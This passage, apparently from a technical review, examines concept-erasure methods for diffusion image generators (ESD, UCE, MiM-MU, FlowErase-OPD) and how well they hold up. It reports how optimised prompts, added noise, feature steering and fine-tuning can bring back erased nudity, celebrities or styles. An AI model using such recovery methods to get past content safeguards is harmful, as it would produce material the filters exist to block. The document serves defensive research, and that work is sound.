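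Neither disturbing the network nor adding an arbitrary meaningful direction is enough to produce the concept. But the features for the erased concept come from the original model, so they could supply what the erased model lacks. In one check, adding them produced the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore say it is unresolved how much information the model retains after erasure.

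The rate also varied widely by type of concept, from 68 percent for objects and 66 percent for nudity to 24 percent for artistic styles and 17 percent for copyrighted characters and logos. A simpler intervention, which added the average difference between the activations without selecting features, raised the rate for styles to 37 percent and brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh and Monet, which the selected features had mostly failed to do. The lower rate for styles therefore does not show that they are easier to remove.

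Detectors can also give false positives, as with some images that had cat fur but no cat. For cats erased with UCE, three human raters judged whether each image showed a recognisable cat in the scene the prompt described. Ten of 20 images generated with the concept's features passed, compared with one of 20 generated with random features, so the effect is real, though the sample is small.

### How hard the test tries

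Lu and colleagues added extra noise during denoising, which lets the model follow paths it would not normally take. They generated 24 images for each prompt and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. Making this many attempts raises the chance of finding it. The classifier recognised the concept in 30.7 percent of the kept images for ESD-x, 27.7 percent for ESD-u and 21.9 percent for UCE. An ordinary sampler with a normal amount of randomness had given 20.4, 13.0 and 16.9 percent, so the extra noise and the selection together added between 5 and 15 points.

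Selection alone can greatly raise a test's success rate, since a 1 percent chance of success per image becomes a 21 percent chance of at least one success in 24 independent images. Shi and colleagues allowed the noise test only one attempt per prompt, and its average success rate was 4 percent.

Both figures are useful, but for different purposes. The best of 24 is relevant to a model's safety because someone who wants forbidden images will try many times. To test whether the concept survived erasure, a researcher must give the same number of attempts to a model that never had the concept.

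Researchers can also overfit a test to the models they study. Shi and colleagues report recovering cats in 76 percent of images after UCE had erased the concept, but they chose the better of two settings based on the test images. When they fixed the procedure in advance and generated new images, they found cats in 7 of 48, compared with none of 48 when they used random features. The difference still suggests a real effect, but a much smaller one than the exploratory result.

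### Testing more than the name

Erasure methods also look better when the test prompts resemble the training prompts. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) compared ordinary prompts with prompts optimised to defeat erasure. With the optimised prompts, the share of images that reproduced the concept rose from 26.5 to 66.7 percent for ESD and from 18.5 to 36.9 percent for UCE. It stayed at about 15 percent for Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts. As with STEREO, such training can work well against text attacks, but this doesn't show how the model would respond to a half-finished image.

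Ordinary language can also get around an erasure. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that a model with "vehicle" erased should not draw a car either, and that testing only the word "vehicle" would miss this. Its benchmark includes narrower terms and phrases that combine the erased concept with other attributes. It also tests for damage to neighbouring concepts and for attributes that end up on the wrong object.

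Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, trace part of the problem to training on a single keyword. A prompt can describe Barack Obama as the first Black US president, or a banana as a yellow fruit that monkeys love, without naming them. The researchers therefore put the forget concept into many contexts and pair each one with a matching replacement, so that "Barack Obama waving" moves toward "a man waving". They report stronger erasure, less damage to other concepts, and better resistance to three recovery attacks, one of them based on noise.

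SFD's forget prompts for nudity are varied, but those for celebrities are only names. If the keyword explanation is right, SFD's celebrity erasures should be easier to bypass than its nudity erasure. Chen and colleagues didn't test this prediction.

### What carries over to a one-step generator

Lu and colleagues tested models that denoise over many steps. How their tests would apply to SFD's one-step generator is a matter of inference.

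Optimised inputs can be used directly on the generator because it still takes a prompt. Searching for them should take less compute, since gradients pass through the network only once. UnlearnDiffAtk had already worked against SFD's nudity erasure. Fine-tuning might also bring back an erased concept, as it often did across the six erasure methods in *Erased or Dormant?*.

A one-step generator cannot be tested by having it finish a partly generated image, because it has no intermediate stage at which to insert one. An experimenter could feed it a noisy photograph instead of the usual noise, but it never learned to handle such inputs, so a poor result would be weak evidence about what its weights contain. Inpainting tests have the same problem. Adding noise at every step amounts to drawing more samples, because there is only one step.

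This removes some routes by which a user might recover the concept, which is an advantage for a released model. It isn't evidence that the concept is gone, because the test can't be run on SFD, and the same weights might fail it badly if someone converted the generator back into a multi-step denoiser. A four-step student is an intermediate case, because it takes its own partly finished images as input and could in principle accept one from another model.

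The substitutes are easy to track during training with a one-step generator, but they would have to be interpreted differently than ESD's. ESD's varied substitutes suggested avoidance because its training target does not specify a replacement. SFD's target specifies automobiles as the replacement for airplanes, so its generator should end up producing automobiles whether it has lost airplanes or only avoids them.

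The definition of removal needs some adjustment because a one-step generator doesn't compute the likelihood of an image. An experimenter could instead estimate how often the concept appears across a broad set of prompts, then search for any combination of noise and text that produces it. An experimenter could also use internal features, since a one-step generator has activations like any other network. Shi and colleagues ran a small pilot on FLUX.1-schnell, a few-step model from which they had erased a breed of dog. The detector found the dog in 11 of 48 images with the concept's features and 8 of 48 with random features, a difference that could easily be chance.

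## March 2026: forgetting without a separate retain loss

In the recovery tests, the methods that erased most thoroughly also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. The usual remedy is a retain loss that covers a list of other concepts. Cheng and colleagues argue that these lists are always too short. In March 2026 they introduced MiM-MU (mutual information minimization for machine unlearning), which has no retain loss and instead uses a forgetting loss intended to do little damage to other concepts.

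### What a retain loss protects

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, measured how erasing a concept affects the concepts most similar to it. Their benchmark, EraseBench, contains over 100 concepts in related groups. After erasing "cat", for example, they prompted for tigers and cheetahs, and after erasing Van Gogh, for Cézanne. They tested five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, each with its default retain settings. The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP recognised the prompted concept.

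| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 |

UCE preserved neighbouring concepts best, perhaps because it erased the least. AdvUnlearn has a retain loss, but that loss uses general COCO captions, and the rate for similar artists still fell by more than half.

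Retaining concepts similar to the erased one can partly protect them, but it can also weaken the erasure. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat", retaining unrelated concepts such as houses and boats didn't prevent distorted images of similar animals. Retaining tigers and panthers helped, though quality stayed below the original model's. As they retained more cat-like animals, the model gradually began generating cats again. The evidence is example images without rates, so it shows that the trade-off exists but not how large it is. Naming a replacement for the erased concept didn't reliably help either. With "Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh and "Internet meme" for Grumpy Cat, the model still generated related concepts poorly.

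Cheng and colleagues tested prompts less related to the target. They erased styles with SalUn, whose retain loss covered pictures of the benchmark's 20 objects, and then generated images from 10,000 ordinary COCO captions. FID rose from 37.31 before erasure to 49.74 after, so the retain loss evidently did not protect prompts it didn't cover.

Measuring this kind of damage requires pictures with more than one label. For *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) took 20 photographs of each of 20 objects, used a commercial service to redraw every one in 60 styles, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results. Because each picture has both a style and an object, they could check whether erasing a style harmed the model's ability to generate objects, and vice versa. The styles are distinct enough for a classifier to identify them in 98 percent of generated images, compared with 56.7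 percent for a classifier trained on real paintings from WikiArt and tested on images from a model fine-tuned on that collection.

How well a method retained objects was a poor predictor of how well it retained styles. EraseDiff kept 98.9 percent of objects recognisable when it erased a style, but only 48.5 percent of styles when it erased an object. UCE and ESD both erased over 98 percent of styles, but UCE kept 47.7 percent of objects and ESD kept 94.0 percent.

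### From mutual information to a training target

The derivation of MiM-MU starts from the images x that the student generates for the forget prompt c_f. The frozen teacher should consider it unlikely that these images fit the prompt. ESD began from the same probability, p(c_f | x). By Bayes' rule,

log p(c_f | x) = log p(x | c_f) − log p(x) + constant

Cheng and colleagues call the difference on the right the mutual information between prompt and image, though strictly, mutual information is the average of this difference over all pairs of prompts and images. The difference is positive when the prompt makes the image more probable and negative when it makes the image less probable.

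A diffusion model doesn't output p(x), but its denoising errors determine it. Writing ε_T for the teacher's noise prediction and ∅ for the empty prompt, the relation is

−log p(x) = ½ ∫ E‖ε − ε_T(z, ∅)‖² dα + constant

where α is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. Roughly, the more probable an image is under the model, the better the model denoises it. The same formula with c_f in place of ∅ gives log p(x | c_f). Subtracting one from the other leaves a difference between two squared errors, which simplifies to

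I = ½ ∫ E‖ε_T(z, ∅) − ε_T(z, c_f)‖² dα

The simplification drops a cross term. That term averages to zero if the images come from the teacher's distribution for the forget prompt, because the teacher's prediction is then the average noise. Once erasure begins to work, the student's images no longer come from that distribution, so the term may not average to zero.

In the toy example, with the two concepts equally common, the error is large for images from the replacement, N(0,1), where the log-ratio averages −7.4 but I averages +6.1. For images from the forget concept, N(4,1), both average 0.63. Because I is a squared form, it is large wherever the prompt changes the prediction a lot, which happens most when the image doesn't match the prompt. Minimizing I by moving the images would therefore favour images of the forget concept.

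The problem remains in the next step. Cheng and colleagues take the gradient of I with respect to the student's weights but leave out the teacher's Jacobian, as DreamFusion did in Score Distillation Sampling. They equate the result with the gradient of a KL divergence, which they write as the average of log p(z) − log p(z | c_f). This is the original difference with its sign reversed, and minimizing it as written would make the student's images fit the forget prompt better.

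MiM-MU escapes these problems because its training never follows that gradient. Instead, its designers look for the state in which the log-ratio is zero, so that the prompt has no effect on an image's probability, and train the student toward it directly:

loss = E‖ε_θ(z, c_f) − ε_T(z, ∅)‖²

Training moves the student's noise prediction for the forget prompt toward the frozen teacher's prediction for an empty prompt. This objective is sensible, but the mutual-information argument does little to support it. The simpler justification for SDD's target also applies here.

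### Is the empty prompt the smallest change?

Many target distributions would make the student ignore the forget prompt. Cheng and colleagues choose the unconditional distribution because, they argue, it is the prompt-independent distribution closest to what the teacher originally generated. A smaller change at the forget prompt should affect other prompts less.

The theorem behind this choice shows that if a single distribution had to replace the outputs for every prompt, the unconditional distribution would lose the least information, averaged over all prompts. MiM-MU replaces the outputs for only one prompt, and the theorem doesn't establish which replacement is best in that case.

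In the toy example, the unconditional distribution is closer to the original N(4,1) than the replacement N(0,1) is, but the smaller change comes from forgetting less, since half of the unconditional distribution is the forget concept. Its KL divergence to the original is 3.4, compared with 8 for the replacement. A mixture of 90 percent forget concept and 10 percent replacement is even closer, at about 0.5.

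A well-chosen replacement can also change the model's output less than the empty prompt does. For "Grumpy Cat", the replacement "cat" presumably changes the output less, since an empty prompt can give a car or a landscape. Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026), in *CoreUnlearn*, assume that this is typically true of replacements. Their own method tries to change even less, only the component of the prediction most closely tied to the concept. However, MiM-MU's target, like SDD's, doesn't require engineers to choose a replacement.

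Closeness at the forget prompt protects other concepts only indirectly. The loss contains no other prompt, so what happens to those concepts depends on how they share the student's weights, and this has to be tested by experiment.

The training images are a further approximation, because Cheng and colleagues use a fixed set of pictures of the concept where the derivation requires fresh images from the student. To erase a style, they take three pictures of each of the 20 objects in that style, 60 in all, and fine-tune the cross-attention layers for 30 passes through the set. That makes 1,800 updates, slightly more than SDD's 1,500, without generating any images during training. However, the method requires pictures of whatever is being removed, unlike ESD, SDD and SFD.

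A fixed set of training images keeps exposing the student to the concept after the student's own outputs have changed, which may make erasure more thorough. The concept is already visible in every image, so most of the forgetting probably happens at high noise, as with ESD and SDD. Because the images cover all 20 objects, the style is the main thing they have in common. This could help the student separate the style from the objects, so some of the good retention may come from well-chosen images rather than from the target.

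### SDD's moving teacher

MiM-MU's loss differs from SDD's only in which model makes the unconditional prediction used as the target. SDD uses the student's prediction, ε_θ(z, ∅), while MiM-MU uses the frozen teacher's. Stop-gradient prevents SDD's loss from changing its target directly, but each update changes weights that the student also uses for the empty prompt. The next target therefore comes from a slightly different model, and SDD's loss has no term to correct this drift.

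Cheng and colleagues tracked SDD and MiM-MU during training as each method erased the object "flame" and the style "Abstractionism". SDD's accuracy on retained styles and objects fell quickly as training continued, while MiM-MU's settled at a high level. The experiment covers only two concepts, and the methods also use different training images, so the results don't show that the moving teacher causes the whole gap.

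Zhao and colleagues provide a cleaner test. They erased common objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven existing methods, then repeated the runs with an extra term that holds the student's empty-prompt prediction to the original model's:

‖ε_θ(z, ∅) − ε_T(z, ∅)‖

For SDD, accuracy on retained objects rose from 74.2 to 82.1 percent, and recognition of the erased object fell from 14.5 to 9.4 percent. Concept Ablation, whose original version also takes its target from the student, gained 7.2 points of retained accuracy. The other five methods gained at most 4.9 points, and ESD, which has a frozen teacher, gained 2.4. One would expect this pattern if a drifting target does harm. But the extra term is also a small retain loss, which would explain why some methods with fixed targets improved too.

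MiM-MU keeps the target fixed but doesn't constrain the student's empty-prompt prediction. With classifier-free guidance, drift in that prediction could bring back some effect of the forget prompt even if the prompted prediction matched its target exactly. Adding the term from Zhao and colleagues to MiM-MU would be an easy experiment.

### Milder forgetting, better images

The UnlearnCanvas results average over 50 styles and 20 objects, erased one at a time. All figures except FID are percentages.

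| | MiM-MU | SalUn | SDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style erased | 80.1 | 86.3 | 83.8 |
| Other styles kept | 94.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 |
| Objects kept | 93.2 | 95.1 | 77.4 |
| Object erased | 81.1 | 86.9 | 84.3 |
| Other objects kept | 91.4 | 96.4 | 79.7 |
| Styles kept | 96.7 | 99.6 | 85.5 |
| Average accuracy | 89.42 | 92.77 | 81.00 |
| FID | 49.14 | 61.05 | 70.40 |

SalUn has the best average, although its six figures average 92.43, slightly less than the published average. MiM-MU, which uses no retain loss, comes second and has the lowest FID of the eleven methods compared. Its improvement over SDD is entirely in retention, since SDD erased slightly more. Nearly one in five of MiM-MU's images still showed the erased concept, so a high average doesn't mean that a method removes concepts reliably.

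The target doesn't account for all of these failures. With 20 equally common objects in the fine-tuning data, a student that matched the target perfectly would show an erased object perhaps 5 percent of the time. The other failures may occur because MiM-MU trains on a bare keyword such as "Van Gogh style", while the benchmark's prompts describe things like a cat in Van Gogh style.

On the COCO captions that SalUn handled badly, MiM-MU's FID was 34.42, lower than the 37.31 of the model before erasure. Cheng and colleagues suggest that erasure repaired some of the harm done by fine-tuning on stylized pictures. That is plausible, and welcome in this case, but it means that removing one style also changed unrelated images. A model without that fine-tuning might have no such damage for the same loss to repair.

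Closely related concepts were harder to preserve. The researchers erased individual dog breeds, flower species and bird species, and gave SalUn retain data only for the neighbouring classes.

| | SalUn: erased | MiM-MU: erased | SalUn: neighbours kept | MiM-MU: neighbours kept | SalUn: others kept | MiM-MU: others kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 95.8 | 100 | 35.8 | 37.5 | 65.6 | 70.0 |
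| Flowers | 66.7 | 100 | 44.2 | 43.3 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
| Birds | 91.7 | 95.8 | 78.3 | 47.5 | 68.3 | 67.4 |

The retain loss made a large difference for birds, where MiM-MU lost many neighbouring species that SalUn kept. For dogs and flowers, SalUn did no better than MiM-MU on neighbours even though it had trained on them, so a retain loss evidently doesn't always protect even the concepts it includes. The comparison omits the original model's accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the low retention was already present before erasure.

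### One request after another

A company that receives removal requests over months would rather update its current model than start again each time. Zhang and colleagues erased six styles in succession and found that earlier styles could partly return as later ones were erased, which they called the rebound effect. Retention could also fail suddenly, as when UCE's average retained accuracy dropped from 81.4 to 29.4 percent at the second request.

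Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with MiM-MU and SalUn. The first style in the sequence was Abstractionism. "Kept" is the average accuracy on retained styles and objects.

| Requests so far | MiM-MU: first style erased | MiM-MU: kept | SalUn: first style erased | SalUn: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 90.9 | 84 | 85.4 |
| 2 | 99 | 86.6 | 79 | 80.3 |
| 3 | 98 | 80.6 | 78 | 71.4 |
| 4 | 99 | 77.3 | 65 | 65.4 |
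| 5 | 100 | 70.3 | 67 | 63.2 |
| 6 | 100 | 67.5 | 64 | 60.2 |

The first style stayed erased with MiM-MU but partly returned with SalUn. However, MiM-MU's retention fell almost as fast, by 23 points compared with SalUn's 25, and it already had most of its final lead after the first request. High unlearning accuracy also becomes easier to reach as a model deteriorates, because a badly damaged image is unlikely to be recognized as any particular style. The six styles also suit MiM-MU unusually well, since it erased each in at least 92 percent of images at the first request for that style, compared with an average of 80 percent across all 50 styles.

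SalUn's rebound resembles the concept resurgence that follows ordinary fine-tuning, because each new request also trains the model on retained pictures. A direct test fits this explanation. The researchers erased Abstractionism from each model, then fine-tuned it for eight passes over a random selection of other UnlearnCanvas pictures. Unlearning accuracy fell from 89 to 13 percent for SalUn and from 100 to 23 percent for SDD, but only from 97 to 86 percent for MiM-MU. Fine-tuning on unstylized photographs did much less harm, leaving all three between 82 and 90 percent. The result is promising for MiM-MU, particularly since SDD's target is so similar, but the test needs repeating on more styles. SDD's accuracy also jumped between 1 and 42 percent during fine-tuning, so single readings are unreliable.

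Lee and colleagues attribute the falling retention to how far the weights have moved. They erased 12 concepts with Concept Ablation, either one after another or together from the original weights. The distance from the original weights kept growing when the concepts were erased one after another, but stayed nearly constant when they were erased together. Extra training steps didn't fully account for the difference, because successive requests still moved the weights much further when they stopped each run at 99 percent unlearning accuracy and compared runs with about 2,100 steps in total.

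MiM-MU's frozen teacher keeps the training target constant, but it doesn't keep the weights near their starting point. When MiM-MU erased the same six styles all at once, 81.1 percent of other concepts stayed recognisable, compared with 67.5 percent after six separate requests, and it still erased 98.3 percent. SalUn erased only 10.8 percent when given all six at once. A company could therefore save its original model and erase the full list again whenever a request arrives, though the work would grow with the list.

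Lee and colleagues also tested remedies that take less compute on Concept Ablation. The best general one was to erase each concept separately from the original weights and merge the resulting models. However, a concept tends to vanish abruptly once the weights have moved far enough, and averaging several models can leave the weights short of that point for some concepts. Another remedy removes from each update the directions that would alter the text representations of similar concepts, such as other styles when the target is a style. This protected similar concepts best, and combining it with the general remedies helped further. It needs only the names of related concepts and no images, so it would suit MiM-MU, whose weakest results were on neighbouring bird species.

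### Many prompts for one concept

The forget prompt may also cause some of the collateral damage, because a prompt alone doesn't specify which part of its meaning the student should forget. Zhang and colleagues tried to erase a combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, while keeping dogs in other styles and other subjects in his. ESD removed 91.4 percent of the combinations, but kept only 4.9 percent of other objects in the same style and 14.7 percent of the same object in other styles.

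Diversified Unlearning, the many-contexts method that Pham and colleagues released in the same month as MiM-MU, makes this clearer. Its basic loss is

E‖ε_θ(z, k + c_f) − ε_T(z, k + c_r)‖²

where k is a context such as "waving". Because the same context appears on both sides, the student has no reason to change how it draws someone waving. The researchers had a language model write about 20 contexts per concept and kept only those that reliably produced the concept in the original model. They added the idea to five existing methods and left each method's retain loss, if it had one, in place.

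In a test that erased ten celebrities at once, a vision-language model rated how closely each image resembled the person, from 0 to 100. For ESD, the added contexts lowered the average score for erased celebrities from 11.8 to 5.5 and raised it for other celebrities from 31.7 to 46.2. For ACE, a newer method, the score for erased celebrities fell from 29.5 to 13.5, with almost no change for the others. The added contexts also reduced the number of nudity detections for ESD on I2P from 377 to 212.

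Some results got worse. With UCE, celebrity erasure improved, but the score for retained celebrities fell from 31.4 to 24.4, and Mario became more recognisable after erasure. ACE's nudity detections rose from 39 to 49. Because UCE edits text representations directly, using whole contextual prompts made it forget the contexts too. Pham and colleagues therefore blended in only 0.1 percent of the context, at the words that name the concept.

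Moderately detailed prompts worked best for erasing the actor Henry Cavill. Even simple additions such as "smiling" beat the bare name, but long prompts with a setting, an activity and a second person weakened erasure, presumably because less of the prediction then depended on Cavill's face.

MiM-MU could use the same idea, but pairing every contextual prompt with an empty prompt would teach the student to ignore the context too. For "Van Gogh painting of a cat", the student would learn to ignore the cat as well as the style. The natural target would be the teacher's prediction for the context alone, "painting of a cat". This is close to using a replacement concept, except that the engineer would delete a name from the prompt instead of choosing a substitute.

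## August 2026: learning from several erased teachers at once

Long lists of concepts are hard to erase, whether one after another or all in one run. In *FlowErase-OPD*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues first removed a different concept from each of 12 copies of FLUX.1 Schnell. The concepts were nudity, Van Gogh's style and ten kinds of object, including churches, parachutes and chain saws. The researchers then used the 12 copies as teachers for a single student.

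The student is the original model plus one LoRA module, and training changes only the module. SFD gives the teacher and student different prompts. This method gives them the same prompt, because the teacher with "church" erased already draws something else for that word.

### Teachers trained by reward

The teachers come from an earlier method by the same group, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowErase-RL*, based on reinforcement learning. The model generates several images for one prompt, a program scores each image, and training makes the better ones more probable. If image i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

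A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of the denoising steps that led to images with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest.

For an object or a style, the reward is the CLIP similarity between the image and the prompt with the concept's name removed. For nudity, the researchers add the output of a detector, with a double penalty for "sensitive" content. A second reward, for unrelated prompts, favours images that fit their prompt and stay close to a reference picture. Training shifts toward this second reward when erasure is going well and away from it when erasure falls behind.

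The method works well for one concept at a time but badly for several at once. When one object was erased, a classifier recognised it on average only 0.77 percent as often as before, and recognised the other nine objects 98.1 percent as often. When five objects were erased together, the figure for the other objects fell to 71.3 percent. When ten were erased, FID on COCO captions worsened to 75.07, compared with 43.55 for the original model.

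Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-OPD*, explain why rewards interfere with one another. A small update that improves one reward changes another by roughly the inner product of their gradients, so if that product is negative, improving one reward lowers the other. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a reward for composing objects correctly, its score reached 0.94, but it fell to 0.73 after they added three more rewards. Separate teachers avoid this conflict during their own training, although the student still has to fit all their behaviour into one set of weights.

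### The loss at each step

On-policy distillation trains a student on its own outputs, with a teacher supplying a target at every step. The technique comes from work on language models. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* contrasts it with reinforcement learning and ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning also uses the student's outputs but typically gives one score for a whole answer. Ordinary distillation gives detailed targets, but on the teacher's outputs, so the student gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

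Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionOPD*, derived the version for image models that FlowErase-OPD uses. Suppose the sampler adds a little noise at each step. From a half-finished image z, the student draws the next image y from a Gaussian with mean μ_θ and variance s² in every direction. From the same z, the teacher would draw it from a Gaussian with mean μ_φ and the same variance, because the sampler's schedule fixes the variance for both. The KL divergence from student to teacher is the average, over the student's draws, of

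log p_θ(y) − log p_φ(y) = ( ‖y − μ_φ‖² − ‖y − μ_θ‖² ) / (2s²)

The normalizing constants have cancelled because the variances are equal. If an image consists of d numbers, the second squared distance averages d·s² and the first averages d·s² + ‖μ_θ − μ_φ‖². Subtracting leaves

KL = ‖μ_θ − μ_φ‖² / (2s²)

By default, however, FlowErase-OPD samples without added noise. Then s is zero, and the KL divergence is infinite whenever the two means differ at all. The loss it uses drops the division by s²:

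loss = Σ_t ½·‖μ_θ(z_t) − μ_φ(z_t)‖²

where the sum runs over the 12 sampling steps. *FlowErase-OPD* presents this as the limit of the KL objective, but Li and colleagues more accurately call it a surrogate. It also worked better for them, training up to five times as efficiently as a sampler with substantial noise.

A deterministic step moves z by the velocity v times the step length Δt, so each term equals ½·Δt²·‖v_θ − v_φ‖². The student therefore matches velocities, which at a given noise level is the same as matching scores up to a scale factor. In the toy example, the velocities for the forget and replacement concepts differ by 4.4 at t = 0.9, where the image is mostly noise, and by 0.5 at t = 0.1. With equal steps, the squared loss is about 80 times larger at the noisier point, so training concentrates on the stage of sampling that determines what the picture will show.

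Gradients don't flow back through the earlier steps that produced z_t, which saves memory. ESD also trained on the student's partially denoised images, but used one noise level at a time.

### Dividing the training among 13 teachers

The original model serves as a thirteenth teacher, the retention teacher. The researchers get it for free by switching off the student's LoRA module. Its prompts are COCO captions, stripped of words that name the erased concepts, and unrelated prompts written by GPT-4. If k stands for a teacher and c_k for one of its prompts, the full objective is

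L(θ) = E_k E[ w_k · Σ_t ½·‖μ_θ(z_t, c_k) − μ_k(z_t, c_k)‖² ]

where the student generates every z_t under the prompt c_k, and w_k is a weight. A prompt about churches goes only to the church teacher, so whatever that teacher has lost outside its own concept never becomes a target.

The retention teacher's share of the training batches rises linearly from near zero to 25 percent over the first ten epochs:

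ρ(e) = 0.25 · min(1, (e + 1)/10)

Sun and colleagues say that retention would dominate without the warm-up because the student starts far from all its targets. That seems wrong for the retention teacher. A new LoRA module normally has no effect, so the student would start as an exact copy of the original model. The warm-up still makes sense because it lets the student move away from the original before retention training pulls it back.

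After the warm-up, an adaptive rule takes over. The program keeps a running average ℓ_k of each concept's loss, made of 90 percent of the old average and 10 percent of the latest value. From these averages it sets how often each concept comes up and how much its loss counts:

share of erasure batches: s_k = ℓ_k^κ / Σ_j ℓ_j^κ

loss weight: w_k = (ℓ_k / mean ℓ)^η, kept between fixed limits

The exponents κ and η control how strongly the rule reacts. Suppose both are 1 and nudity has three times the loss of every other concept. Nudity then comes up three times as often and counts three times as much each time, so its total weight is nine times that of any other concept, unless a limit applies.

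The largest ℓ_k, which is the loss on the hardest concept, also controls the retention share. The share rises by 3 percentage points if this loss is 0.001 or less and falls by 3 points if it is 0.004 or more. It always stays between 15 and 30 percent.

*FlowErase-OPD* describes the rule as removing the need to tune each concept by hand, but nudity starts with four times the sampling weight and three times the loss weight of the other concepts. It gets these higher weights because COCO captions describe many people, and the retention teacher trains the student to keep drawing them as before.

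The rule also measures only how far the student is from its teacher. Leghettas and Püschel (2026), in *BEM*, point out that zero loss shows that a student matches its target on the training inputs, but does not show how well it erases or retains anything else. The loss could be zero for a teacher that still draws some churches, and the rule would then move effort elsewhere.

### Results on FLUX.1 Schnell

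The table compares the student with the original model and with FlowErase-RL applied either to one concept at a time or to the whole list. The I2P row gives the number of NudeNet detections, and FID uses 30,000 COCO captions.

| | Original | FlowErase-RL, one concept | FlowErase-RL, all together | FlowErase-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed body parts on I2P | 602 | 53 | 168 | 66 |
| Breasts and genitalia only | 199 | 25 | 51 | 34 |
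| Average attack success (%) | – | 8.73 | 23.80 | 6.08 |
| Erased objects recognised (% of original rate) | – | 0.77 | 5.5 | 0.62 |
| FID | 21.98 | 21.27 | 64.74 | 21.11 |

The student nearly matches the specialists and does far better than training on all the concepts together, especially in image quality. ESD did much worse on this model, with an average attack success rate of 50.80 percent for nudity alone and 77.94 percent for the full list.

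"Attack success" here is the number of exposed body parts after erasure as a percentage of the number before, so it can't be compared with SFD's attack result, which counted successful prompts. The average also includes the ordinary I2P prompts. Without them, it is 5.3 percent for the student and 8.7 percent for the single-concept method, which slightly widens the student's lead. The MMA and Ring-A-Bell prompts, which make up four of the six attack sets, came from existing collections. The student withstands those prompts, but a search aimed at the student itself might find more effective ones.

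The student's lead over its teachers on objects comes entirely from churches, where the rate fell from 4.2 to 0.8 percent. The average across the other nine objects rose slightly, from 0.39 to 0.60 percent. For Van Gogh's style, the classifier's rate was 0.00 for the student and 0.04 for its teacher, apparently none and two of 50 images. ESD also scored 0.04, so this test barely separates the methods. Zero in 50 is also compatible with a true rate of about 6 percent.

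It is also doubtful that one student achieved all the headline results. Sun and colleagues compared training lengths:

| Epochs | Nudity remaining (%) | Objects remaining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.96 | 5.24 |
| 2,000 | 10.63 | 1.18 |
| 4,000 | 12.79 | 0.62 |

The count of 66 body parts matches the result after 1,000 epochs (10.96 percent of 602), but the object figure of 0.62 percent matches the result after 4,000. The longer run would leave about 77 body parts, which is still less than half the number for FlowErase-RL on the full list, so the main conclusion holds. But after 1,000 epochs, the student is hardly better on objects than FlowErase-RL was when it erased all ten together.

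The same problem affects the test of the method's parts. Distillation from the erased teachers alone left 11.29 percent of nudity detections and 4.60 percent of object recognitions. Adding the retention teacher improved FID from 45.33 to 41.36 but raised nudity detections to 32.56 percent. The adaptive rule lowered them to 10.96 percent, with an FID of 42.05. This is good evidence that the rule helps with nudity, but the drop in object recognitions from 5.27 to 0.62 percent could reflect longer training instead.

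### What the student inherits

A student that copies its teachers perfectly also copies their failures. The clearest evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, where Sun and colleagues used ESD models as teachers because they had limited computing power. The original model's images had 621 exposed body parts. The ESD teacher's images had 357 and the student's had 356, so distillation preserved the teacher's partial erasure almost exactly.

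On FLUX, detections of male genitalia rose from 4 in the original model to 11 in the nudity teacher, and the student had 8. These counts are small and may include false alarms, but they are consistent with the student having copied this flaw from its teacher. The student did better than that teacher under attack, though, so copying doesn't explain all of its behavior. The other teachers' erasures may also weaken the student's response to strange prompts. *DreOPD* (2026) notes that a student shared among several tasks tends to interpolate among its teachers, which could help or harm any particular concept.

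The student can also pick up a teacher's side effects. *FlowErase-RL* lists reduced variety among its limitations, a common result of reinforcement learning. The student would learn this reduced variety on forget prompts, while the retention teacher should preserve variety elsewhere. A teacher may also learn to score well while producing worse images. When Li and colleagues rewarded legible text, one training method often produced badly degraded images that still scored high.

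Preparing the teachers probably takes the most training time. Neither FlowErase paper gives a total training time, though both list heavy computation as a limitation. In the *DiffusionOPD* experiments, which combined three image-quality skills, the teachers took 47, 33 and 86 hours and distillation took 11. The reported total of 97 hours assumes that the teachers train in parallel, so it includes only the slowest teacher and distillation. Training the teachers one after another would bring the total to 177 hours, more than the 128 to 148 hours for the methods that trained one model on all the skills. The comparison may be more favorable for removal requests, because old teachers can be reused and each new request needs only one new teacher and another round of distillation.

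Separate erasures can also be combined with less computation. *Z-Erase* (2026) merges LoRA modules without further training, on the grounds that updates for different concepts hardly overlap. *Mosaic* (2026) keeps the modules separate and blends their velocities by image region, so that each erasure acts only where its concept would appear. *FlowErase-OPD* does not compare its method with either, so it is unclear how much the extra distillation helps.

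### Untested: neighbours, longer lists and later fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues did not report results for retained objects because all ten objects in their test were erased. But ImageNet has hundreds of other classes, and they could have checked other spaniels after erasing the English springer. FID on general captions would hardly change if the model lost a few dog breeds. The training prompts, such as "a photo of a church near the beach", also closely resemble the test prompt, "an image of a church", so the low rates may not hold for descriptions that avoid the word. Twelve concepts is also a short list for a company, and the researchers say they lacked the computing power to try 50.

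They didn't fine-tune the student after erasure either. There is strong reason to expect the concepts to return, because the original weights remain unchanged beneath the LoRA module. Every retention batch switches the module off to recover the unerased model, and anyone who receives the module as a separate file can do the same. A developer could merge the module into the weights before release, but a user who had the public FLUX.1 Schnell weights could use those instead.

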